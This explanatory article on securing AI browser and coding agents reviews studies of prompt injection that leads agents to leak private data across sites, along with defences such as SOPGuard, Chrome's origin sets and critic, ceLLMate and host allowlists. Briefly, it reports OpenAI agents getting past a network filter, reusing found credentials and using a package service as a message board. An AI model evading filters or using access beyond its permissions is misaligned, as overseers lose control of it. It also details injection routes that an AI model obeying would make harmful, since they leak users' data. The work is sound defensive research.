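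| http | shop.example | 80 | /orders/5521 | No, the scheme and port differ |
| https | help.shop.example | 443 | /orders/5521 | No, the host name differs |
| https | shop.example | 8443 | /orders/5521 | No, the port differs |

The path, which identifies a page within a site, doesn't affect the origin. A customer's ticket and the shop's own order record therefore have the same origin if the shop serves both from one host, as in the first row. Everything else must match. The address in the second row may lead to the same order on the same machine, but it has a different origin because the connection isn't encrypted, so someone on the network could have altered the page.

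The browser gives each page's scripts the origin of that page. When a script tries to read data from another page, the browser compares the two origins and refuses the request if they differ. Even when a site embeds another site's page in a frame, as many do with advertisements, neither page's scripts can read the other page unless the sites explicitly allow it. The details vary between browser features, which is why W3C cautions that "there is no single same-origin policy".

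### Neither a script nor a person

The policy restricts scripts but not people. Ana can copy a customer's address from the order page and paste it into a carrier's claim form, and the browser won't stop her. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this a manual data flow, because the user knows about and authorizes the transfer. The policy exists to prevent automated flows, in which software moves data between sites without the user's involvement.

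A browser agent doesn't fit either description. It is automated, and text on a page can steer it much as code steers a script. But it also reads one site and types into another, as a person does. In the case of the photo, the theft could go like this:

1. The agent opens an order page in Ana's signed-in session and reads the buyer's name and address.
2. The agent follows the link in the next ticket to the customer's website. A note there tells support staff to confirm the last order they handled before the photo will load.
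3. The agent types the name and address into a box on the page.
4. A script on the customer's website reads the box and sends its contents to the customer.

The browser allows the script in step 4 because it reads only its own page, and no script ever read data from another origin. As at Tymshare, the system applied its rule correctly, and the harm came from a deputy that the rule didn't cover.

The agent can also see across frames. Some agents work partly from screenshots, which show an embedded page alongside the page that contains it. Browser designers had no reason to separate the two on screen, because they expected only a person to be looking.

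How much data an agent can leak depends on where it runs. Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) distinguish three arrangements in *Mind the Web*. The first kind of agent runs in a browser extension and works in the user's own browser, with its open tabs and signed-in sessions. The second opens a fresh browser on the user's machine, without saved logins. The third runs on a remote machine, away from the user's browser and files, although some products of this kind let the user sign in and save the session. An attacker can target any of these agents without breaking in, by posting a comment, a review or an advertisement on a page that the agent will read.

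### Seven browsers in early 2026

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested how seven browsers with built-in or added agents handle the boundaries between origins. They ran the tests in late January and early February 2026, using their own pages on two domains. One page stated that a woman called Alice likes cats, and it embedded a page from the other domain that stated she likes horses. If the agent answered that Alice likes horses, it had read the embedded page.

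They recorded an ability if the agent showed it at least once. When an agent failed, they tried at least three times in fresh chats. A "no" in the table therefore doesn't prove that the agent lacked the ability.

| Agent | Reads an embedded page from another origin | Reads a tab from another origin | Types into a page when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes |
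| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through chat memory | Asks to switch to agent mode |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

None of these agents simply followed the same-origin policy. The agents that didn't read embedded pages from another origin didn't read same-origin ones either, so they seem to have received less of the page. In Firefox, for example, the agent got only the outer page's text, and only when the user clicked a button to summarize it. Copilot could read every open tab but couldn't type anything into a page, which gives an attacker fewer ways to get the data out.

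Roesner and Kohlbrenner stole text from another domain through ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode. Their page embedded a page from that domain and contained an instruction to put any summary into a form that submitted itself. When the user asked for a summary, Atlas included the embedded text and filled in the form, which sent the text to the attacking site. The attack also worked in reverse, with the embedded page taking text from the page around it. This is probably the greater danger, because sites with private data often refuse to be embedded in other sites, or load there without the user's login, but many of them embed advertisements from third parties.

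Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet also met the conditions for this attack, since they could read the embedded page and type into the outer one. They refused the simple instructions in the test, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner weren't trying to write sophisticated injections and argue that a better one might succeed. On these browsers, the same-origin policy therefore holds only if the model resists prompt injection.

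The same weakness could let one site act on another. Claude for Chrome can run its own code inside any page, and in one demonstration an embedded page got the agent to change the page containing it, though only after the user had confirmed. Agents with memory create a further risk that doesn't require injection. Near the end of the tests, Comet could list the animals that Alice liked on pages it had visited earlier. An agent could likewise read a false telephone number on a fake bank site and give it to the user weeks later in answer to a question.

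The Atlas demonstration used a simplified injection, and OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end injection attack. The objection is accurate but doesn't address the finding, because the study assumed that an injection would sometimes succeed and examined what the browser would then prevent. Perplexity also declined the report, and Anthropic and Firefox didn't respond, according to the University of Washington. Roesner described good exchanges with Google, Microsoft and Brave. Gifts from Microsoft, which makes Edge, helped fund the research.

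The paper recommends that people avoid such browsers for now. On the study's website, Roesner and Kohlbrenner give the milder advice to be cautious, and single out Claude for Chrome because it can run code in pages. This advice concerns the browsers as they were in early 2026, and the companies may have changed them since.

### How often agents carry data across

The theft on Atlas shows that an agent can cross the boundary, but not how often it would. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues released SOPBench, a test they built to measure this. It pairs ten kinds of source page, which hold private data, with five destinations. The sources include bank, pharmacy and email pages, and the destinations imitate X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Nearly all the pages are synthetic, so no real person's data was at stake.

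In each attack run, the user first gives the agent a task involving private data on a source page, then a harmless task on a destination page, such as replying to a comment. An attacker has planted an instruction on the destination page for the agent to write the private data there. The run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker requested.

The researchers tested three open-source browsers (VisualWebArena, SeeAct and BrowserOS) and two closed products (Comet and Atlas). With handwritten attacks, the violation rate for the open-source browsers ranged from 3% to 100%, depending on the browser, the model and the pair of sites. For BrowserOS with GPT-5.4, the rate varied greatly by destination. It averaged about 20% across the ten sources when the destination was Reddit, but it was 100% for nine of the ten when the destination was Google Forms. The attacker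 controls the whole form on Google Forms, and a form that asks for personal details looks normal.

The attacker can also use a language model to rewrite the planted text, run the agent, and keep the versions that work best. Against the same browser and model, this raised the average success rate on Reddit to just over half. A low success rate for handwritten text may therefore show only that nobody has tried very hard yet. Handwritten attacks on saved copies of real pages made BrowserOS leak the data in 40% to 100% of runs.

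The figures for the closed browsers are much rougher. The researchers had to operate Comet and Atlas by hand, so they ran each pair of sites only three times, compared with 100 times for the open-source browsers. An agent that leaked data half the time would show no leaks in one pair out of eight. Three runs are therefore too few to compare Atlas on banking and Discord, where it leaked once, with Atlas on email and X, where it leaked all three times. The total across all 50 pairs is steadier. Atlas with GPT-5.5 leaked data in 99 of 150 runs, though newer models may do better.

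### Leaks without an attacker

Wang and colleagues also tested for leaks on pages where nobody had planted anything. They embedded a source page in a destination page and asked BrowserOS to summarize the whole page and write the summary into a text box. With all three models, the summary included private data from the embedded page in every run (a violation rate of 1.00).

When the agent instead visited the two pages one after the other, with no planted text, the researchers saw no violations. An agent with private data in its context doesn't seem to leak it unless something prompts it to, at least in these tasks.

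The rate of 1.00 is easy to misread, because the user had asked for a summary of everything on the page and the agent provided one. Ana might well call that obedience. The result does show that the agent treats a page and its frames as one document, though browsers have kept them separate for thirty years. But the situation probably doesn't arise often, since a site with private data must let another site embed it, and the user must want a summary of both posted on the outer page.

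### SOPGuard

One possible defence is to detect pages that contain an attack. Wang and colleagues tried five detectors and found none that worked well on both hostile and clean pages. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of the hostile pages but also flagged between 6% and 44% of the clean ones, depending on the kind of site. BrowseSafe missed between 41% and 64% of the hostile pages. No such detector could help with the embedded pages, which contained no attack.

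The other approach is to extend the browser's old rule to the agent. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), a security company's post from January, made this its main recommendation to developers. Google's Chrome limits which origins its agent can use for a task. SOPGuard, which Wang and colleagues built into BrowserOS, lets the agent visit any site but tracks what it carries from one to another:

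1. **Label on reading.** When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard saves the text in a database and labels it with the page's origin.
2. **Inherit on deriving.** When the agent produces something new, such as a summary or a total, SOPGuard asks the agent's model which saved items it used. The new text inherits the labels of all of them.
3. **Compare on writing.** Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard looks up the text in the database. If it finds no match, it asks the model where the text came from, as in step 2. It then compares the labels with the origin of the page.
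4. **Ask the user.** If any label differs from that origin, SOPGuard holds the action and shows a warning that names the origins. The agent types the text only if the user clicks "Approve".

Let L(t) be the set of origins on a text t. If t draws on the saved items in the set J, then:

L(t) = the union of L(j) for every item j in J

SOPGuard asks the user before the agent writes t into a page with origin d whenever:

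L(t) ⊄ {d}

Suppose Ana's agent reads on the shop's site that Dan paid $90 for his order. It then reads on the carrier's site that the carrier lost the parcel on 3 May. From these it writes the sentence "The carrier lost Dan's $90 order on 3 May." The sentence draws on both sites, so it has both labels. What happens next depends on where the agent writes it:

| Text | Labels | Destination | SOPGuard's response |
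|---|---|---|---|
| The date of the loss | Carrier | The carrier's claim form | Lets the agent type |
| The full sentence | Shop, carrier | The carrier's claim form | Asks Ana, because of the shop's label |
| The full sentence | Shop, carrier | A reply in the shop's ticket system | Asks Ana, because of the carrier's label |
| The full sentence | Shop, carrier | The customer's photo site | Asks Ana, because of both labels |

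Ana would want to stop only the last of these transfers. The claim is part of her job, and Dan would like to know what happened to his parcel. SOPGuard can't tell these cases apart, so it prompts the user instead of blocking the transfers.

SOPGuard could avoid step 2 by giving every new text the labels of everything the agent has read. That would be safer, but it would bring back label creep, with warnings even for replies that used only the shop's own records.

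### What SOPGuard achieved

With SOPGuard, the violation rate in SOPBench fell to 0.00, with and without attackers. BrowserOS did about as well on ordinary web tasks as before, with no statistically significant difference in completion over five repetitions of each of four task sets. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer on average. The extra model calls also cost money, but the paper doesn't give an amount.

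The researchers measured the labels separately. They had the agent read pages from two to ten origins and then derive a series of results, some from earlier results. People identified the true origins of each result. The score for each result was the number of origins in both the correct and the inferred set, divided by the number in at least one of them. If the correct labels are "shop" and "carrier" and the model infers only "carrier", the score is 1/2.

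GPT-5.4 and o3 averaged at least 0.955 for every number of origins. GPT-5.4-mini stayed above 0.9 with up to eight origins. The strict method, which adds every label, scored much lower throughout because it attached many origins that the result hadn't used.

These are good scores for a model that has to reconstruct its own sources. But an average of 0.955 could mean that 9 results in 100 each lack one of their two labels. Such an error causes a leak only when it removes every label that differs from the destination. If the sentence about Dan's order loses the shop's label, only the carrier's remains, and the agent enters Dan's details in the carrier's claim form without asking. If it loses the carrier's label instead, SOPGuard still asks first, because the shop's label remains. On the photo site, either label would be enough to trigger the warning.

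### A model that labels its own data

Random errors of this kind may be tolerable, but an attacker can try to cause them deliberately. Steps 1 and 4 and the comparison in step 3 are ordinary code, but the model determines which sources a new text came from, and its input includes the attacker's page. The customer's photo site could add a note claiming that the requested details come from this page alone. If the model follows the note, it gives the text the photo site's label, which matches the destination, so the text passes.

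Wang and colleagues tested this attack on 100 randomly chosen cases from SOPBench. Handwritten versions hardly raised the violation rate above that of the original attacks. Versions refined by a model raised it slightly, but needed far more attempts than the originals. The researchers give two reasons why the attack is hard. If the agent copies text that is already in the database, SOPGuard uses the stored label and never queries the model. If SOPGuard does query the model, the planted text has to mislead the model twice, first into writing the private data and then into misstating its source.

 

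This is encouraging, but the test covered only 100 cases and one kind of attack. SOPBench also counts a leak only when the agent copies the requested data exactly, which is probably when the database lookup helps most. An attacker who asked for a paraphrase of the data would make SOPGuard depend more on the model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist, such as attacks on an agent's intermediate results, and that weaker models may label data too poorly for the method to work.

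FIDES avoids this weakness with its stricter labels, while SOPGuard accepts some uncertainty about them so that it can interrupt less.

### Leaks within one origin

Even perfect labels would leave a large gap in protection, because an origin is a poor guide to what is private or trustworthy. In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that restoring the same-origin policy is neither sufficient nor necessary to protect users of browser agents. Their examples are persuasive, though they had a reason to look for weaknesses in SOPGuard, because SPIDES is a competing defence and several of them worked on FIDES.

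In one test, a private message on a social network contained an instruction for the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into her public profile. The message, the address and the profile all had the same origin. SOPGuard never asked for approval, and the leak succeeded in all 25 runs. In another, the user wanted to compare a discount on one site with the regular price on another, so the agent had to carry the product's name between them. The name wasn't secret, but SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs, 33 times in total.

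Across 56 attacks on a set of 28 linked test websites, the success rate against SOPGuard ranged from 53.2% to 73.2%, depending on the model. These are worst-case rates, because in most of the attacks the researchers replaced the model's choice with the attacker's intended actions once the model had read the attacker's text. Half of the attacks also aimed at unauthorized actions, which SOPGuard doesn't claim to prevent, rather than at leaks. The rates therefore reflect how much SOPGuard's rule leaves uncovered and don't measure how often it would fail in ordinary use.

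SPIDES stopped every attack in the same test. It uses separate labels for different parts of a page, so a shop's price and a stranger's review can be labeled differently. The operators of trusted sites have to supply these labels and keep them correct, which few have any reason to do yet. In its normal setting, SPIDES also required more approvals than SOPGuard, at 1.84 per completed task compared with 0.22.

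The shop has the same problem as the social network. Its tickets, order records and refund form share an origin. If a customer writes a ticket that persuades the agent to enter $480 in the refund form, SOPGuard allows it because the amount stays within the shop's site. The shop could give tickets their own origin by serving them from a separate host, but SOPGuard would then ask Ana whenever the agent used a customer's words in the order system, even for honest claims.

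### The user's click

When SOPGuard raises a warning, Ana makes the final decision. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research in which people often missed or ignored security warnings, and frequent requests also tire reviewers. At 0.22 approvals per task, SOPGuard's requests might be rare enough to keep her attention. But a job like hers, which moves between the shop and the carrier all day, could produce a warning for every claim.

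The warning also has to give Ana enough information to judge. Wang and colleagues describe a pop-up that names the origins involved. If a planted instruction on the carrier's site made the agent add three other customers' addresses to Dan's claim, the warning would list the shop and the carrier, just as it would for an honest claim. Ana could catch the theft only if she was also shown the claim's text and read it.

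Zverev and colleagues assumed an ideal user who can tell harmless requests from unsafe ones, so the 0.00 doesn't measure how well people would do this. An ordinary user would refuse some honest claims and approve some thefts. The paper classes a transfer that the user approves as a manual flow and no longer a violation, so a theft that Ana approved wouldn't count.

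## How can an agent be limited to certain sites and hosts?

SOPGuard lets an agent visit any site and checks the data it takes there. Ana would have fewer warnings to judge if her agent could not open the customer's photo site, or could view it but not type into it. A browser or network can enforce such a limit by restricting the agent to the sites it needs for its task.

Suppose Ana is signed in to 20 sites, including the shop's order system, her bank and her private email. An agent that can read and type on all of them can carry data from any site to any of the other 19, for a total of 20 × 19 = 380 possible flows. To clear the refund queue, the agent needs to read the carrier's site, the warehouse's inspection reports and the card company's payment records, and to type only in the shop's order system. Limiting it to that access leaves three flows, all into the shop's order system.

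In general, if the agent may only read on r sites and may both read and type on w others, then:

number of flows = r × w + w × (w − 1)

The first term counts flows from the read-only sites to the writable ones, and the second counts flows among the writable sites. The count weights all flows equally, although one flow into a stranger's website could do more harm than the three that remain here. It also leaves out flows within a site, such as the one from a customer's ticket to the shop's refund form.

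### Agent Origin Sets

Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, a post from Google's Chrome security team, describes a design called Agent Origin Sets. For each session, Chrome keeps a set of read-only origins, whose content the agent may see, and a set of read-writable origins, where it may also click and type. For the refund queue, the design would work like this:

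1. Ana asks the agent to clear the queue. The planning model, or planner, proposes the origins it wants to use.
2. A gating function decides which of these origins are relevant to the task and which set each belongs in. It never sees the content of web pages.
3. Chrome gives the planner content only from origins in the two sets. If a page embeds an advertisement from any other origin, the planner doesn't receive that part of the page.
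4. Chrome lets the agent click and type only on read-writable origins.
5. If the planner wants to open a page from a new origin, a model checks whether the origin is relevant before Chrome loads the page. The same check applies when a page sends the browser to a new origin by itself.

The planner may also use pages Ana has chosen to share with it, but it can't add an origin based on what it reads there unless the gating function approves it.

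Step 3 would prevent the kind of theft that Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out on Atlas, provided the gate left out the embedded page's origin. The planner would then never receive the page's text, so no instruction from an attacker could make the planner copy it.

The protection depends on how well the gate judges which origins are relevant. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found it unclear how Chrome does this, or how well it would resist malicious input. A customer can't address the gate directly, but can influence which origins the planner proposes, because the planner reads the ticket. If the ticket links to a photo of the broken cup on the customer's website, the planner will probably request access to that site, and a photo of damaged goods seems relevant to a refund. If the gate makes the site read-only, the agent can see the photo and the note asking for other customers' details, but it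 can't type those details into the box.

### Addresses that carry data

An agent can leak data even to a site it is only allowed to read. To load a page, the browser sends the page's address to the site, and an address can contain any text, including a customer's name. If the agent puts Dan's details in an address on the photo site and opens it, the site's owner receives them even though the agent typed nothing into the page.

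Chrome's design therefore limits model-generated addresses to known, public ones. Ordinary code makes this check, so planted text can't override it. An address made up to hold Dan's details would almost certainly fail the check. Some legitimate addresses would presumably fail too, such as the one for a private page tracking Dan's parcel, unless the agent could reach that page by following a link.

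### A model that vets actions

Chrome's design also includes a User Alignment Critic, a separate model that reviews each action the planner proposes before the browser carries it out. The critic decides whether the action serves the user's stated goal. It sees only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, which is meant to stop a web page from influencing it directly. Parker says CaMeL and the dual-LLM pattern partly inspired this arrangement.

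When the critic rejects an action, it gives the planner feedback so that the planner can try again. After repeated failures, the planner can hand the task back to the user. Like Progent's error messages, the feedback could also help a misled planner find an action that passes.

The critic should be good at catching actions that have nothing to do with the task. If a ticket led the planner to open Ana's private email, the critic could recognize that this doesn't help to clear refunds. The $480 refund would be much harder to catch, because Ana asked for refunds to be paid, and the reasons to doubt this one are in the ticket and the order's history, which the critic may not have access to. The attacker also has some indirect influence, because the planner chose the order and the amount after reading the ticket.

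Chrome also asks the user to confirm before the agent opens a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks and medical services, and before it signs in with a saved password, which the model never receives. Before purchases, payments and messages, the agent "will try to pause" for permission. That wording is weaker because the browser has to recognise such an action first, which is less exact than looking up a site on a list.

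Google tests these defences with automatically generated hostile sites and pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach, but Parker doesn't report how often attacks succeed.

### What Chrome has shipped

In the post, Parker describes the full design but says that the first version tracked only the read-writable set. This could mean two things. If the agent could visit only origins in that set, the four sites in Ana's task would all be writable, which allows 4 × 3 = 12 flows instead of three. If Chrome limited where the agent could type but not what it could read, the shop's order system could receive data from all 19 of her other sites.

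Google launched auto browse, the feature that lets Gemini operate Chrome, on 28 January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). At first it was available only to paying subscribers in the United States, as The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips* reports. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests around that time, Chrome with Gemini read embedded pages when they asked about a page the user had open. Chrome may treat such a page as content the user has shared, so the result doesn't show whether auto browse could also read embedded pages.

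Bawa (2026) reports in *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* that by April, Google was tuning the defences based on real use and had built more sets of attacks to test them. The origin limits still seemed unfinished in August. In *Future Mode Part 2*, a post for Chrome's business customers, Berschadski (2026) describes the critic as part of auto browse, but says "we are extending" Chrome's existing site isolation with the origin limits.

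The public code of Chromium (2025), the open-source project on which Google bases Chrome, gives more detail. In a copy from June 2026, the browser made these checks when the agent tried to move to another page:

1. It looked up the destination in the company's policy. If an administrator had explicitly allowed or blocked it, there were no further checks.
2. It consulted a second list of allowed and blocked moves.
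3. If neither list settled the matter and the new page had the same origin as the current one, the agent could continue.
4. For a different origin, it checked a list of sensitive sites and asked the user about any match, unless the user had already confirmed that origin.
5. If the site wasn't sensitive and the agent had already used that origin, or a server had told it to, the agent could continue.
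6. Any other origin counted as new. Depending on the settings, the browser asked a server, asked the user or let the agent continue.

Chromium enabled these navigation checks by default but left the confirmation of new origins off, so step 6 let the agent continue. Ana's agent could therefore go from a ticket to the customer's photo site without this code checking whether the site was relevant. A comment in Chromium also describes a "dark launch" mode, likewise off by default, in which the browser checks a new origin with the server but only records the result. Developers use such a mode to find out how often a check would interrupt people if they enforced it.

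These defaults don't show what users have, because Google can probably change such settings remotely and its servers may run their own checks. Public evidence suggests that the critic and the warnings about sensitive sites are in use, but it doesn't show that the two sets of origins are.

Which sites the agent can reach matters more as Google extends the feature. Since July, Gemini Spark, another Google agent, has been able to work in Chrome with the user's signed-in accounts and saved credentials if the user permits it. Sood (2026) notes in *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome* that sensitive actions still need approval. By October, paying subscribers in India could use auto browse too, according to Kanchwala in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*.

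A company's own policy comes before Google's judgement of relevance in the order of checks, so the shop could explicitly block sites it never wants the agent to open. It should be more careful about explicitly allowing sites, since an allowed site also skips the check for sensitive sites. Berschadski adds that a paid version of Chrome for businesses applies a company's rules against data loss to agents as well as people. These rules limit the agent to Ana's own rights, which are wider than the refund queue requires.

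### Rules on requests instead of clicks

A list of allowed origins can let an agent type on the shop's site, but it can't let the agent reply to tickets while forbidding it to change customers' addresses. Both actions happen on the same origin, and the browser handles both as clicks and typing. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents a system, ceLLMate, that can distinguish between them.

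Meng and colleagues argue that rules about clicks can't work well. A rule might permit a click at a certain point on the screen, but the button at that point changes with the page and the size of the window. Rules about the agent's tools don't work much better. In a preliminary experiment, they stopped an agent from opening Hacker News directly, but the agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked on the result.

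Whatever the agent clicks, the browser must send the website a request before anything changes there. These requests use HTTP, the protocol through which browsers and websites communicate, and are much easier to interpret than clicks. For example, on GitLab, a site where programmers store and discuss code, a request that submits data to the page for access keys adds a key to the user's account. Anyone holding that key could get into the account's projects. ceLLMate inspects each request to limit what the agent may do on a site, whereas Chrome's designers limit where it may act.

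To interpret the requests, ceLLMate needs a map of the site, which Meng and colleagues call an agent sitemap. Each entry gives a pattern for recognising a request and the name of the action it performs. The site's developers, or someone else the user trusts, then write rules about these actions. A map and rules for the shop might include the following:

| Request | Action in the map | Rule for the refund queue |
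|---|---|---|
| Fetch an order page | View order | Allow |
| Submit text to a ticket | Reply to customer | Allow |
| Submit an amount to an order's refund form | Issue refund | Allow if the amount is at most $200 |
| Submit text to a customer's address form | Change address | Refuse |

Sometimes the request doesn't contain the value that a rule depends on. When a customer places an order on Amazon, the total appears on the checkout page but not in the request, so ceLLMate copies it from the page. The total could be out of date if the agent changes a quantity and immediately checks out. To prevent this, ceLLMate slows down rapid actions until the page has updated.

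A rule can also limit the number of requests. Meng and colleagues added this option because a rule allowing a purchase under $50 would otherwise allow two purchases of $49. The shop could allow at most 40 refund requests for a queue of 40 tickets. The refund service would still need its running total for each order.

### Choosing rules for a task

The developers write the rules in advance, and a language model selects the ones a task needs. It first predicts from the user's request which sites the agent must use. Then, for each site, it reads the rule descriptions and picks the smallest set that is enough for the task, filling in values such as a spending limit. The model is given only the request and the rules, so a web page can't influence its choice.

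The user sees the selected rules and can correct them before the agent starts. After that, the rules stay fixed unless the user changes them. If the user doesn't name a site, as in "purchase a coffee maker", the agent gets no permissions. Users therefore have to specify where the agent should work, but the system doesn't have to guess.

Progent requires its model to write rules, which is harder than selecting them. Meng and colleagues tested three models on 209 tasks from shopping, travel and programming sites. Each model chose exactly the right rules in more than 94% of tasks in every category. Filling in values was harder, and the models got both the rules and the values right in 81% to 97% of the 32 shopping tasks that needed values.

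Some mistakes gave the agent the wrong permission. When asked to create a wishlist and add a sofa under $300, one model chose the price-limited rule for adding items to a shopping cart. It apparently matched the rule to the price but failed to distinguish a wishlist from a cart. In other cases, a model granted more than the task needed or left out a rule the task required. Ana could correct such errors in the confirmation window if she read it carefully.

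### What ceLLMate's tests show

Meng and colleagues wanted to test ceLLMate against attacks on GitLab, but the planted instructions in the existing benchmark rarely worked even on unprotected agents. They therefore tested the worst case by replacing the agent with 12 scripts that carried out the attackers' goals directly. The scripts tried to do things such as steal access tokens, delete projects and add an attacker's key to the account. The rules allowed only reading and writing GitLab issues, which are discussion threads about a project, and ceLLMate blocked all 12 scripts.

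Because no model had a chance to refuse, the test shows that the protection doesn't depend on the agent's good judgement. But every script needed an action that the rules excluded, so the result mainly confirms that the code enforces its rules. The user's tasks, commenting on an issue or upvoting it, were also simple.

An attacker can still do harm through permitted actions, as the ceLLMate paper acknowledges. ceLLMate doesn't track where data came from or read the content of a comment. If Ana's agent may reply to tickets, a planted instruction could get it to put Dan's address in a reply to Cara, and ceLLMate couldn't distinguish that request from an honest reply. It leaves those checks to systems such as FIDES and SOPGuard.

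ceLLMate's checks add little time. A series of 11 page visits on GitLab took 13.93 seconds without it, 14.94 seconds with a map of 100 entries and 16.02 seconds with 300. This increase of 7% to 15% is small compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model.

### Who would draw the maps

The main obstacle is that someone must write a map for every site and update it when the site changes. Meng and colleagues wrote one by hand that covers 51 of GitLab's functions. They compare the work to documenting a site for programmers and expect developers to do it to protect their users. If an entry is missing or wrong, the affected requests get no more protection than they have today.

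Ana's shop has good reason to map its own order system, since the agent's mistakes would hurt the shop. The carrier has much less reason to map its site for the shop's benefit. Volunteers might map some of the remaining sites, as they do for the shared lists that ad blockers use, but they can't see every request that a private business system accepts. ceLLMate therefore seems most practical for a company whose agents work mainly on its own sites.

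The ceLLMate prototype is a Chrome extension, so another extension that alters requests could interfere with it. A browser maker could avoid this by building the checks into the browser. ceLLMate also doesn't interpret WebSockets, which are connections that stay open to carry a stream of messages, often in a site-specific format. Many sites use them for live updates, and a change made over a WebSocket would not match an entry in the map.

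### Host allowlists for coding agents

A browser can't enforce rules on connections that don't pass through it. If the shop's developers use a coding agent to maintain the refund page, the agent writes and runs programs that can try to contact any machine on the internet. Companies therefore often limit coding agents to the hosts on an approved list, called an allowlist.

The usual way to limit an agent to certain hosts is to run its commands in a sandbox that can reach the network only through a proxy. When a program in the sandbox requests a connection to a host, the proxy checks the host's name against a list and either connects or refuses. The proxy must run outside the sandbox so that the agent can't edit the list. The sandbox must also block direct connections, because programs can ignore a setting that tells them to use the proxy.

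Most connections are encrypted, so the proxy can see the host name, the time and the amount of data, but not the page, the account or the content. The company can configure the sandbox to let the proxy decrypt its traffic. The proxy could then enforce rules like ceLLMate's, but it would also see every password and token in that traffic, which makes it a valuable target for attackers. Meng and colleagues describe filters outside the browser as authoritative but coarse, and say they may affect other activity on the same network.

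Products differ in how much internet access they give agents by default. According to OpenAI's 2025 documentation, the cloud version of Codex had no internet access by default while the agent worked, although setup scripts could still download software. Users could allow access to a preset list of common software sources, to hosts they chose or to the whole internet. According to GitHub's documentation from the same year, its Copilot coding agent had a firewall that was on by default and allowed access to a recommended list of software sources, but the firewall did not cover the MCP servers the agent was connected to, only commands the agent ran. Companies often change these settings, so users should check the version they run.

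Filters can also fail. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's agents got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India.

### What a host name leaves open

Even a host filter that works perfectly can't distinguish between accounts on the same host. The shop's coding agent needs GitHub to store its work, and anybody can open an account there. Suppose the agent reads a public page with a planted instruction to copy the shop's code to a stranger's project. The instruction can include the stranger's access token, so restricting the permissions of the agent's own token wouldn't help. The proxy would allow the connection because GitHub is on its list. To stop the copy, it would have to decrypt the request and check whose account it used.

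The same problem arises with any permitted host that accepts uploads from the public. These hosts include file-sharing services and many sites for publishing software, building forms or reporting errors. A private host has the same problem if several agents can write to it. In July, OpenAI's agents used the package service as a message board, although it was a service they were supposed to use. Before adding a host to the list, the shop should therefore check who else can read what the agent leaves there.

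Limiting the agent to requests that only fetch data removes the easiest ways to upload something, but an address can still carry data out, as on the photo site. To read that data, the attacker has to see which addresses the agent requested, which is easy on a host the attacker runs and usually hard on one run by a reputable company.

An allowlist also does little to keep out malicious text from the sites it permits. A site that hosts public code or discussions contains text by strangers, any of which may include planted instructions. If those instructions mislead the agent, the list still limits which sites and hosts it can reach next.

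Lists work best for tasks whose sites somebody can name beforehand. Suppose Ana asks her agent to find a cheaper supplier of cups. Nobody knows which suppliers it will find, and it may need to type into their contact forms. Even if it used only the 20 sites from the earlier count, reading on ten and typing on the other ten, the formula would give 10 × 10 + 10 × 9 = 190 flows, half as many as an unrestricted agent has. If the list grows during the task, Ana or a model must decide whether to allow each addition, and the agent will often have found the new site on a page that a stranger wrote.

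Ana could split the work between two agents. The first could search the open web without access to the shop's systems, so it would have no customer data to leak. It could give its list of suppliers to the second, which can open the shop's records but only a few outside sites. A hostile supplier might still plant an instruction in the text passed between them, but the second agent would have few places to send anything.

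The refund queue needs no such division because the agent needs only four sites. A short list of allowed sites would keep the agent away from the customer's photo site and Ana's bank. But the list has to include the shop's order system, and the agent can pay the $480 through that system alone.

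## What can the service that receives the request check?

Once the agent is confined to the right sites, the shop's order system is the last place where a check could stop the $480. That system can check where a request comes from and what it asks for. Checking the source is the older and more widely available method. It keeps out strangers with stolen credentials but does much less to stop an agent misled by a ticket.

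### Where the request comes from

Every connection carries the network address of the machine or network that opened it. The shop can set a source-network condition so that its refund service accepts connections only from the shop's own office and servers. An attacker elsewhere can't easily fake one of those addresses, because the service's replies would go to that address and not to the attacker.

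A stolen credential is much less useful if it works only from its owner's network. In July, OpenAI's agents used credentials they had found in a public dataset, which would have been of little use to them under this restriction. But once the agents were running code on Hugging Face's own workers, their requests to its other systems came from inside the company's network.

An address also identifies a network, not a program. Everybody in the shop's office may share one address, and several companies may share one at a cloud provider. Ana's agent runs on her laptop or on the shop's server, so its requests come from an expected address no matter what it has just read.

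A more exact check ties the credential to one program. An ordinary access token works for anybody who has a copy. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which the IETF published in 2023 as RFC 9449, binds the token to a cryptographic key:

1. The program around the model creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and gives out the public key, which others use to check them.
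2. When it requests a token, the program signs a short message with the private key. The authorization server writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token.
3. With each refund request, the program sends the token and a newly signed proof. The proof contains the request's method (such as fetching or submitting data), its address, the time and a fingerprint of the token.
4. The refund service checks the signature and compares the key with the fingerprint in the token. It also checks that the proof is recent and describes this request.

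Someone who copies the token from a log can't produce the proof. A valid proof shows that the sender can use the agent's key, but the program will sign any call the model proposes, including one that a customer suggested. The proof also doesn't cover the body of the request, where a refund form normally puts the amount. Signing the amount too would stop anyone from changing it on the way to the service, but the model would have chosen $480 before the program signed it.

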